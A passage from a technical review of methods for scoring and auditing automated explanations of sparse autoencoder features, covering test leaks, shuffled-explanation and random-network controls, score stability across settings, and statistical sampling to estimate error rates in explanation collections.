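None of this proves that the model scorers used the leaks. Gemini accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark, which suggests that position influenced it, although those texts may also have been harder. Llama showed no clear effect, and neither model followed the mark count. Llama's scores could therefore come entirely from the explanations, but a score of 0.838 can't show this on a test where counting the marks scores 0.969. Rerunning the test with other settings wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Building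 Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) documents that scores vary with pipeline settings, but a leak that is present under every setting doesn't add to that variation.

### Swapping the explanation

A more direct control is to give the scorer an explanation that belongs to a different feature. Chen did this on new texts without the position leak. The texts for each of 49 GPT-2 features included about five 64-token passages in which the feature was active at a random position, and five random passages. Predicting activity at the centre now scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. With Jev, the right explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features.

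The control can also expose a scorer that ignores explanations. Chen tested two small open models of the same general type as Jev on OpenAI's neurons, and they did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. Chen also trained a small model on Neuronpedia's 17-token examples to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 on new features. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so most of what the first model learned had little to do with explanations. On the passages with random positions, its score fell to 0.193. Any scorer trained on texts like Neuronpedia's could have the same problem.

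The swapping control shows that a score depends on the explanation, but not that the score can separate a correct explanation from one that is far too broad. An explanation only has to be roughly relevant to beat one chosen at random. For the feature that responds to the programming language Dart, "web development instructions" might well beat an explanation about pizza.

### Removing the leaks

Fuzzing is easy to repair. Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length, so that the two groups had matching mark counts. This lowered the counting rule's score from 0.969 to 0.499, and the score of a rule that accepted texts with a mark on the central token from 0.979 to 0.494.

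If the leak had inflated the model scorers' results, those results should have fallen too. The score from Llama 3.1 70B, which produced many of the stored scores, changed by only −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen replaced it with Gemma 3 27B, whose score rose by 0.028. The Gemma result is weaker because a quarter of the model's responses were in the wrong format.

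Cutting texts at random positions removes the position leak from simulation tests. Jev's score fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on new texts cut this way, but the new texts were also longer, and length explains far more of the drop than the leak does. When Chen varied length and peak position separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the peak changed it by −0.006.

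It is still unclear whether leaks have distorted published rankings. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored and new texts, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a preregistered test didn't show that the leak had reordered them. However, the test's sensitivity is unknown. Chen tried to measure it by planting a position leak in real texts, but the planted leak hardly changed the ranking, so the test had little to detect.

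Chen also checked one published comparison, between a larger and a smaller SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for the larger and 0.73 for the smaller. Matching the marks changed the gap between the two SAEs by only 0.004. This gives little support to the published ranking, however, because Chen's local scorer put the larger SAE slightly behind with either set of marks, by less than the margin of error.

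### Models that have learned nothing

Even with a perfect test, a high score might not show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the usual pipeline to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. If high scores did show that an SAE had found learned concepts, these models should score poorly.

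The team trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. The measure was fuzzing AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a random activating text above a random non-activating one. The scores of the original and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, but the original scored higher for the smallest models. A control, in which a token received new random numbers every time it appeared, scored near chance.

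The likely reason is that a random network still receives the same input numbers whenever the word "cat" appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "cat", and "the word cat" is a correct explanation that is easy to score. To measure how common such features are, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its strongest examples. H is zero if the feature is active on only one token. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where features tend to be more abstract, but not in the randomised ones. The two kinds of network therefore did have different features, and the scores missed the difference.

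Defenders of SAEs made much the same point when the result came out. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter notes that single-token features are the easiest to explain, and that the random-network examples in the paper's appendix were all of this type. The commenter adds that when Anthropic trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023, many of the features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. In another reply, a commenter blames evaluation methods and bets that features from random networks are much worse than real ones. Heap and colleagues could accept most of this. They call the scores useful but insufficient, and allow that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs.

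A high-scoring explanation of a random network's feature may be exactly right about when the feature is active, so a high average score doesn't prove that a collection describes things the model has learned. A collection with many single-word features can have a good average even if its explanations of abstract features are poor, and safety audits depend mostly on the abstract ones. An auditor could check for this by reporting scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features.

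Retraining the SAE is another way to tell the two cases apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found that features from a random GPT-2 can have high detection scores, but those features didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In its "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction starts out random and must stay close to that starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and then judged 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. It also came close to them on tests of how well single features identify known concepts and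 how well they can be used to edit the model's answers.

This is weaker evidence against explanation scores than it first appears. Explanations mostly describe when a feature is active, which depends on W_enc, and the soft-frozen version restricts only the directions in W_dec. Its W_enc is free to learn, so there is no reason to expect its activations to be meaningless. The directions can also turn by up to 37 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. The version with a random, fixed W_enc is a fairer test of the scores. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the scores do at least partly detect that kind of randomness. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

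The problem also affects other metrics and other kinds of model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs on images, and one of its metrics, CKNNA, gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

### Tests with known answers

Random baselines can't show whether a score can detect a slightly wrong explanation, so researchers also need cases where they know the right answer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) starts with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets and tests it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron is active on every dog, but its recall is 0.67, because it misses the cat. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. The correct explanation, "pet", is perfect on both measures,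 so it ties with "dog" if the score uses only precision and with "animal" if the score uses only recall.

They turned this idea into two tests. Both start with a list of the inputs that fit the correct explanation. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several image and language models. The last column comes from a separate test on units with known concepts, where 1 means that every correct explanation scored above every incorrect one.

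| Score | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |

Correlation works very well when it is computed over all inputs, but simulation tests normally use a mixture of top and random texts, and on that mixture it often fails to detect that an explanation is too broad. Paulo and colleagues note that this sampling introduces bias but reduces noise and takes little compute. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI's method had rated highly.

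Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, has the same weakness when a feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in a proportion p of texts, and an explanation fits all of those texts plus an equal number of others. Half of the texts that fit it are wrong, but the share of non-activating texts accepted is only p/(1 − p), so

BA = 1 − p / (2(1 − p))

For a feature active in one text in a thousand, an explanation twice as broad as it should be scores 0.9995, which is 0.0005 below a perfect score.

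Less extreme cases are just as misleading. Suppose a feature is active in one text in a thousand, and an explanation fits 80% of its activating texts and 1% of the others. The explanation's balanced accuracy is about 0.9, but its precision is only around 7%, because it fits about twelve non-activating texts for every activating one. Most SAE features are rarely active, so this problem affects much of any SAE collection. Choosing between candidate explanations by balanced accuracy also creates a systematic bias toward broad ones, because a narrow candidate loses points for everything it misses, while a broad one loses almost nothing for what it wrongly includes. The obvious remedy is to score explanations on a random sample of texts with F1 or correlation, but this requires very large samples, since a feature this rare activates in only about one text per thousand.

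Researchers can also build the whole system that a model has to explain. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 functions with known descriptions. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The best agent, which used GPT-4 and could choose its own inputs, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed a local exception. On functions that respond to a concept, its success rate rose from 56% to 89% when it started with some examples. These agents are more than three years old, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

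In *FIND*, a GPT-4 agent had to write both code and a description for functions that transform strings. Its code reproduced all ten test outputs for 23% of the functions, but a judge model using its descriptions picked the matching example out of three 82% of the time. The description test was more lenient because a description only had to fit the matching example better than it fit two examples from unrelated functions. This is the same weakness as in the swapped-explanation control.

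### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes a rule that combines the first two controls. Let S be the best score that any rule can get on the same texts without the explanation. A score is evidence about an explanation e only if

score with e > S

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

The stored fuzzing scores for GPT-2 fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev meets both conditions on the new passages, where its score was 0.331, while the best single position for all features gave 0.015 and shuffled explanations gave 0.013.

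An auditor has to choose which explanation-free rules to try, preferably in advance, and can never be sure the best one is among them. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show that the explanation has the right breadth. Showing that requires a score that passes the missing-labels and extra-labels tests.

A score can also fail the rule even when it clearly depends on the explanation. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, but the order of the texts in the file was enough to score 0.227. In such cases, the auditor should repair the test texts and score the explanations again before judging them.

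## How scores change with the evaluation settings

An auditor with time to check only a few hundred explanations will probably start with the lowest-scoring ones. This makes sense if a second run of the scorer would give the lowest scores to mostly the same explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, calls this property stability, meaning that results hold up under changes that should not affect them, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase.

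Sinie van der Ben and colleagues tested the stability of explanation scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash graded every explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment changed one setting:

- the text collection (the Pile, which is general web text, or C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
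- the random draw of ten example texts from a feature's 100 strongest, repeated five times with a new explanation each time
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases).

For comparison, the team also scored features from three SAE designs with everything else fixed.

### Two measures of agreement between runs

The first measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patients agree. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define its simplest form as

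ICC = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σᵥ²)

Here σᵣ² is the variance of the true differences between explanations and σᵥ² is the variance of the noise. At 0.5, the noise is as large as the differences that the score is supposed to detect. With k runs, the estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where B is k times the variance of the explanations' average scores, and W is the variance of a single explanation's scores across runs, averaged over explanations. Suppose three explanations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 in one run and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 in the next. Their averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so B = 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. Each pair of scores has a variance of 0.02, so W = 0.02 and the ICC is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

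An ordinary correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores between runs. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one run and 0.6, 0.3 and 0 in the next, their correlation is a perfect 1, but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is only 0.6. An auditor who flags everything below 0.5 would flag one explanation in the first run and two in the second. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the ICC because correlation can greatly overstate reliability when one run is systematically higher than another.

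The second measure asks whether the same features come out on top. If A and B are now the sets of the k highest-scoring features in two runs, with N features in all, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J by chance ≈ k / (2N − k)

lift = J / J by chance

J is the Jaccard overlap. If two top-ten lists share four features, they contain 16 different features, so J = 4/16 = 0.25. With N = 250, the chance level is 10/490, or about 0.02, and the lift is about 12.

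### Which changes mattered

Rewording an explanation had little effect on most scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) across paraphrases was 0.860 for simulation, with an interval of 0.783 to 0.930, and 0.824 for detection, but only 0.240 for fuzzing. Changing the explainer also had fairly little effect on detection scores, whose ICC was 0.747 to 0.846.

Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives, so they hardly differed between features. This may be why they were not very repeatable. The stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia average well above that range and may be more repeatable.

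A new random draw did the most damage. The ICC fell below zero for both simulation and purity. A true ICC can't be negative, and Liljequist and colleagues put negative estimates down to chance, especially in small samples. Their formulas also suggest another cause. If the average score shifts between runs with variance σ_c², the simple estimate becomes roughly

(σᵣ² − σ_c²/k) / (σᵣ² + σ_c² + σᵥ² − σ_c²/k)

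which can be negative even when explanations do differ. They therefore advise against the simple ICC when such shifts are present, but it is the version that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws.

The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws. It was 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124 on Pythia, and 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128 on Apertus. The draws rank in the same order on both models, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. Something in the set-up, perhaps the way each run picked its texts, probably moved the scores of most features together.

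Simulation scores remain unreliable even after correcting for the shifts. On Pythia, σ_c² is about 0.057, and the variance of scores within a draw averages 0.072. If the simple ICC is zero or less, σᵣ² is at most 0.057/5, or about 0.011, so the ICC without the shifts is at most 0.011/0.072, or about 0.16. Shifting every score by the same amount can't change a ranking, yet the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped no more than expected by chance, with a lift of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus.

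The draw experiment may still overstate how much an ordinary rerun would change the scores. Pythia's average simulation score on the Pile was 0.705 when the explainer received the ten strongest texts, but 0.19 across the five draws. Barely half of the features had at least ten activating texts in the collection, so for many features the "100 strongest" texts may have included some with little or no activation.

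### Dividing up the variance

To compare all the settings at once, the team treated each score as a sum of separate effects:

score = μ + feature + text collection + draw + explainer + SAE design

The table gives the estimated variance of each effect as a percentage of the total, with Pythia first and Apertus second. A similar term covers paraphrases.

| Score | Text collection | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
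|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

On Pythia, the draw accounts for half of the simulation variance and the SAE design for 2%. Each row adds up to about 100 without including the features, so the percentages are shares of the variation due to the settings, not of all variation. The formula also has no term for a setting that raises some features' scores and lowers others', so the ICC and the overlap are better guides to individual verdicts.

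These results make it harder to compare SAE scores across papers that used different texts and draws. On simulation, the Matryoshka design had the lowest average of the three designs on Pythia and the highest on Apertus. Comparing SAEs within one paper is safer, because they can all share the same settings. Design also mattered more in one case, detection on Apertus, where its 15% was close to the draw's 17%.

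### Stable averages, unstable verdicts

The average detection score can stay nearly the same while the top-ten lists change substantially. In the draw experiment on Apertus, the average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604, but the top-ten lists had a lift of 0.99, so they overlapped about as much as random lists would. Changing the explainer on Pythia moved the average only from 0.643 to 0.637, but the two top-ten lists had a lift of 2.56, which means they had about one feature in common.

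Averages are stable because independent noise cancels out. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 250 scores has noise of 0.2/√250, or about 0.013, even though the individual scores are still as noisy.

Small tests add to the problem. The study's detection test uses yes-or-no answers on 20 texts, half of them activating, so scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features tie. These ties make the selection of the top ten features partly arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used SAEBench's 14-text test, where one changed answer moves plain accuracy by about seven percentage points.

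Van der Ben and colleagues measured overlap among the highest scores, but an auditor usually wants the lowest. The same noise affects both ends. If scores follow a bell curve and the averages don't shift between runs, the ICC determines how much of the lowest tenth would reappear in a second run. The share is about 56% for an ICC of 0.8 and 32% for an ICC of 0.5. For an ICC of zero it is 10%, the same as picking explanations at random.

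So an auditor who reads only the lowest scores will spend much of the time on explanations that scored low by chance, and will miss bad ones that scored high by chance. If an explanation scores d below the average, its expected score on a rerun is only ICC × d below the average. With an average of 0.6 and an ICC of 0.5, an explanation that scored 0.2 has an expected score of 0.4 on a rerun, even if nobody has changed it. An auditor who rewrites the flagged explanations and scores them again will therefore probably see an improvement even if the new versions are no better. Scoring the old and new versions on the same new texts gives a fair comparison.

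Averaging several runs helps if the score has some reliability to begin with. If the noise is independent between runs, the average of m runs has a reliability of

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Four runs raise an ICC of 0.5 to 0.8. Starting from 0.1, it takes 36 runs, and starting from zero, no number is enough.

### Similar wording, different scores

A score depends on the test texts as well as the explanation. Checking whether the explainer writes much the same thing each time would be less work, but it doesn't show that its scores are stable. Five draws for one Pythia feature gave nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The detection score was 0.650 every time.

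The usual measure of similar wording is also hard to interpret. It turns each explanation into a list of numbers and computes the cosine between the lists, where 1 means the same direction. The algebra explanations averaged 0.964, but the explanations of an Apertus feature averaged 0.814 even though they described headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions or assembly code, depending on the text collection. A cosine above 0.8 may therefore mean only that both texts are short descriptions of language. Across whole experiments on Pythia, explanations were more alike between draws (0.892) than between explainers (0.853), although new draws lowered simulation scores more than new explainers did.

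Scores can also stay steady while the explanations change completely. Another Apertus feature was explained as headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub, with simulation scores between 0.677 and 0.823. Each explanation presumably fits its own collection, much as the neurons in BERT seemed to mean different things on different texts, so the steady scores are not evidence that any of them is a good general explanation.

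### Noise or a real difference between texts

Neither a random draw nor a paraphrase should change the verdict on an explanation. A new text collection can reasonably change it, because a feature may respond to different things in novels and in code. The study separates the effects of the draw and the collection by varying the draw while keeping the collection fixed.

The explanations of one Pythia feature show a real difference between datasets. They mention bacteria on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia, and computer viruses on code, and their simulation scores stayed between 0.694 and 0.881. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents infection in a broader sense. If so, each explanation is too narrow, and an auditor should combine the explanations rather than average their scores.

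Other cases are less clear. A second feature's explanation described products and services when the examples came from the Pile (simulation score 0.813), but disclosures and directives when they came from Wikipedia (0.444). The feature might have two meanings, or the explainer might have received poor examples from Wikipedia. Drawing several sets of examples from each collection would help distinguish these possibilities. If the explanation changes between collections but hardly at all between draws from the same one, the difference in text is probably the cause.

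The text collection also determines which features can be scored. Of the Pythia features studied, 258 were active at least once on the Pile, but only 215 on Wikipedia and 190 on all four collections. Requiring ten activating texts would have removed 45% of the Pythia features and 51% of the Apertus features. A change in the average score may therefore reflect a different set of features, unless the auditor compares only features that appear in both runs.

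### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test to run before anyone relies on a set of scores. The user varies one setting, preferably the random draw because it takes the least compute to repeat, and runs the evaluation several times with everything else fixed. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-k lists have a lift of at least 2. On Pythia, the team's five draws took 5,970 calls to language models and about six hours.

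These thresholds are low for an audit. At an ICC of 0.5, only about a third of the features in the lowest tenth would be there again if they were rescored. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of 2.6, which passes the threshold. The team calls the thresholds a minimum for comparing SAEs and notes that good reliability usually requires an ICC of 0.75. An auditor who plans to act on individual scores should aim for at least 0.75 and measure the overlap among the lowest scores instead of the highest.

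The accompanying checklist asks researchers to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- the number of activating examples and how they chose them
- the number of draws
- the explainer and its version
- at least one measure of stability.

The study doesn't call for reporting the scorer, which is odd because companies retire models and a replacement may grade differently. It also never varied the scorer. Gemini Flash did all the grading and also wrote the paraphrases, which could make scores look more stable under rewording than they are. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459, while the ICC for simulation fell less, from 0.860 to 0.797.

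The evidence comes from one layer in each of two models, with 100 to 267 features per condition, and the team does not claim that the results hold elsewhere. It also concerns reliability, not validity, so a scorer that relied on the cues Chen found in test texts could still pass the Stability Check.

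## Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Scores can be consistent and still wrong, so at some point people have to read the explanations themselves. A team that has time to read only a few hundred out of a million should pick them at random, because only a random sample lets the team estimate the error rate in the rest of the collection.

### What a spot check proves

If reviewers read n random explanations and judge k of them wrong, the estimated error rate is p̂ = k/n, with a 95% interval of

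p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

About 95% of intervals made this way contain the true rate. With 30 errors in 300, the interval is 10% ± 3.4 percentage points, which means between 66,000 and 134,000 wrong explanations in a million. The size of the collection has little effect on the width of the interval. Reading 300 explanations from an SAE with 16,384 features gives an interval only 1% narrower than reading 300 from a million.

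The formula breaks down when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives 0 ± 0. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate p could be before a clean sample became a surprise. A sample of n is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n explanations contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collection's error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 explanations without an error, up to about 1% of the collection could still be wrong at that confidence level, or 10,000 explanations in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 explanations without an error, and a single error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

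The estimate assumes that reviewers judge each explanation correctly. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct explanations, a perfect collection of a million explanations will seem to contain 20,000 errors. Reviewers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error. For example, "web development instructions" is too broad for the feature that responds to Dart, and two teams that treat overly broad explanations differently will report different error rates from the same sample.

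### Clusters that a sample misses

Suppose a million explanations include 1,000 bad ones with a common cause, such as an explainer that describes every misspelling feature as informal writing. A random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 explanations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A single bad explanation looks like an isolated slip. If it takes three to suggest a pattern, reviewers must read about 6,300 explanations to have a 95% chance of finding three, which takes 105 hours at a minute each. The 1,000 bad explanations raise the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

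### Stratified samples

A stratified sample divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws separately from each. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the collection, and reviewers find an error rate of p̂_h among n_h explanations from it, then

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

standard error = √[Σ W_h² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h]

Stratifying the sample helps most when error rates differ between strata. It is reasonable to stratify by layer, because later layers tend to have more abstract features, or by activation frequency, because rarely active features give the explainer few examples. Auditors can also stratify by automatic score or topic. A poor choice does little harm if they review each stratum in proportion to its size. If the automatic scores are mostly noise, for example, the strata have similar error rates and the estimate is about as precise as one from an ordinary random sample.

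Suppose 100,000 of a million explanations have low scores and 40% of these are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 900,000. The overall error rate is then 8.5%. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 400 reviews.

| Reviews of other / low-scoring explanations | Overall rate | Rate among low-scoring ones |
|---|---|---|
| 360 / 40 (proportional) | 1.29 | 7.7 |
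| 320 / 80 (best for the overall rate) | 1.23 | 5.5 |
| 200 / 200 | 1.43 | 3.5 |

An ordinary random sample of 400 gives the overall rate a standard error of 1.39 percentage points, so even the best division improves on it only slightly. The equal division is slightly worse for the overall rate but gives a much better estimate for the low-scoring group.

If auditors oversample a risky stratum, they need to weight each reviewed explanation by 1/π, where π is its chance of selection. Suppose a collection has 100,000 low-scoring explanations and 900,000 others, and reviewers read 200 from each group. Each low-scoring explanation they read then represents 500 in the collection, and each of the others represents 4,500. If they find 80 errors among the low-scoring explanations and 10 among the others, the estimated total is 80 × 500 + 10 × 4,500 = 85,000, or 8.5%. Without the weights, the estimate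 would be 90/400, or 22.5%. An auditor who reads only suspicious explanations may find more errors per hour, but can't estimate the overall rate from them.

Oversampling can also reveal a cluster if the auditor has some idea where to look. If the 1,000 bad explanations fall within a topic of 5,000, then 30 random explanations from that topic miss them all with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. The advantage disappears if the auditor samples every topic equally. A million explanations make 200 topics of that size, so reviewing 30 from each takes 6,000 reviews, and an ordinary random sample of 6,000 would also very probably include some of the cluster. A safety auditor would do better to review 30 explanations from each of the ten topics that matter most, or 300 in total.

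If the auditor sorts explanations into topics by their wording, a sample from the deception stratum shows whether units labeled as deception respond to deception, but it can't include a deception feature that the explainer described as, say, formal business writing. To catch such features, the auditor can run texts that involve deception through the model and sample from the units that activate, whatever their explanations.

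### Samples taken in batches

It is often easier to choose a few SAEs and read a batch of explanations from each than to draw from the whole collection. Explanations in a batch share an SAE and perhaps a text collection and a prompt, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named the resulting loss of precision the design effect. For batches of m explanations,

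design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = n / design effect

The ICC is the same statistic as before, but here it measures how much more alike explanations are within a batch than between batches. With 20 batches of 15 and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so 300 reviews give as much information as 125 independent ones. If reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the error rate, instead of 1%. In the extreme case, where every batch is entirely right or entirely wrong, the 300 reviews give as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

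A simple random sample from the whole collection has no such design effect, even if most errors share a cause, because each draw is independent. But the estimated error rate applies only to that collection. If the pipeline runs again with a new prompt or new example texts, it may make a different mistake thousands of times. A sample of 300 explanations from the first run counts as only one observation of how errors vary between runs.

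### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A language model can judge every explanation in a collection more cheaply than any human team could. Its verdicts are biased, however, and collecting more of them makes the estimated error rate more precise without removing the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to remove the bias with a small set of human labels.

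Let Y be 1 if people judge an explanation wrong and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the model judge flags it. Over the whole collection,

average of Y = average of f − average of (f − Y)

The first average on the right is known, because the judge has read everything. The second is the judge's bias, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. A random sample of n human-checked explanations is enough to estimate it, so with N explanations in all, the corrected rate is

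θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

where the second sum covers only the human-checked ones. Its standard error is

√[σ²(f)/N + σ²(f − Y)/n]

Suppose the judge flags 12% of a million explanations. People check 400 at random and find that it missed an error in 8% of them and raised a false alarm in 3%. The judge's rate is therefore five points too low, and the corrected rate is 12 + 8 − 3 = 17%. The difference between the judge's flag and the human label, f − Y, has a variance of 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075, which gives a standard error of √(0.1075/400), or about 1.6 points. With the human labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.17 × 0.83/400), or about 1.9 points.

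Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, for averages, survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Their framework extends it to medians and regression coefficients and makes no assumptions about the judge's accuracy. But it assumes that the human-checked explanations are a random sample and that nobody used them to build the judge. A team that improves the judge's prompt by studying its mistakes on the 400 checked explanations therefore needs to label a new random sample for the correction.

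### Why the gain is modest

In the example, a million verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 125 more human labels would. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 44 explanations in the sample on which the judge and the reviewers disagree, and reducing it takes a more accurate judge, not more verdicts. If the judge missed errors in only 1% of explanations and raised false alarms in another 1%, the standard error would be 0.7 points, about what 2,800 human labels would give.

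A bad judge makes the estimate worse than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this, at least in large samples, by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄_sample)

Here Ȳ is the error rate people found in the sample, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's flag rates in the collection and in the sample. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With a very large collection, the best value is close to Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which is about 0.66 in the example. If people found errors in 18% of the sample, and the judge flagged 13% of the sample but 12% of the collection, the sample probably had a slightly higher share of bad explanations than the collection, and the estimate would fall to 17.3%.

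No unbiased method that uses only these verdicts and labels can do much better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example r² is 0.33, so the limit is about 1.5. A tenfold gain needs a correlation of about 0.95. They also proved that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but makes mistakes at least as often as the explainer. For a collection in which 5% of the explanations are wrong, the judge must therefore be right more than 95% of the time before it can more than double the value of the labels.

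A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 83% of the explanations in the example and contribute nothing, so high agreement is not enough. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw more than a twofold gain, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Audits of older collections could benefit, since a judge from late 2026 is far stronger than GPT-4o mini, which wrote many of Neuronpedia's explanations.

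### Tests of corrected judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a different correction, which medical statisticians know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity q₀, the share of correct explanations that it accepts. If the judge flags a share p of the collection, then

θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

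In the example, 68 of the 400 explanations are wrong and the judge flags 36 of these, so q₁ is 0.53. The judge accepts 320 of the 332 correct ones, so q₀ is 0.96. All the corrections give an estimated error rate of 17%, but their precision differs.

| Method | Estimated error rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 0.03 |
| 400 human labels alone | 17% | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 17% | 2.7 |
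| Prediction-powered inference | 17% | 1.6 |
| PPI++ | 17% | 1.5 |

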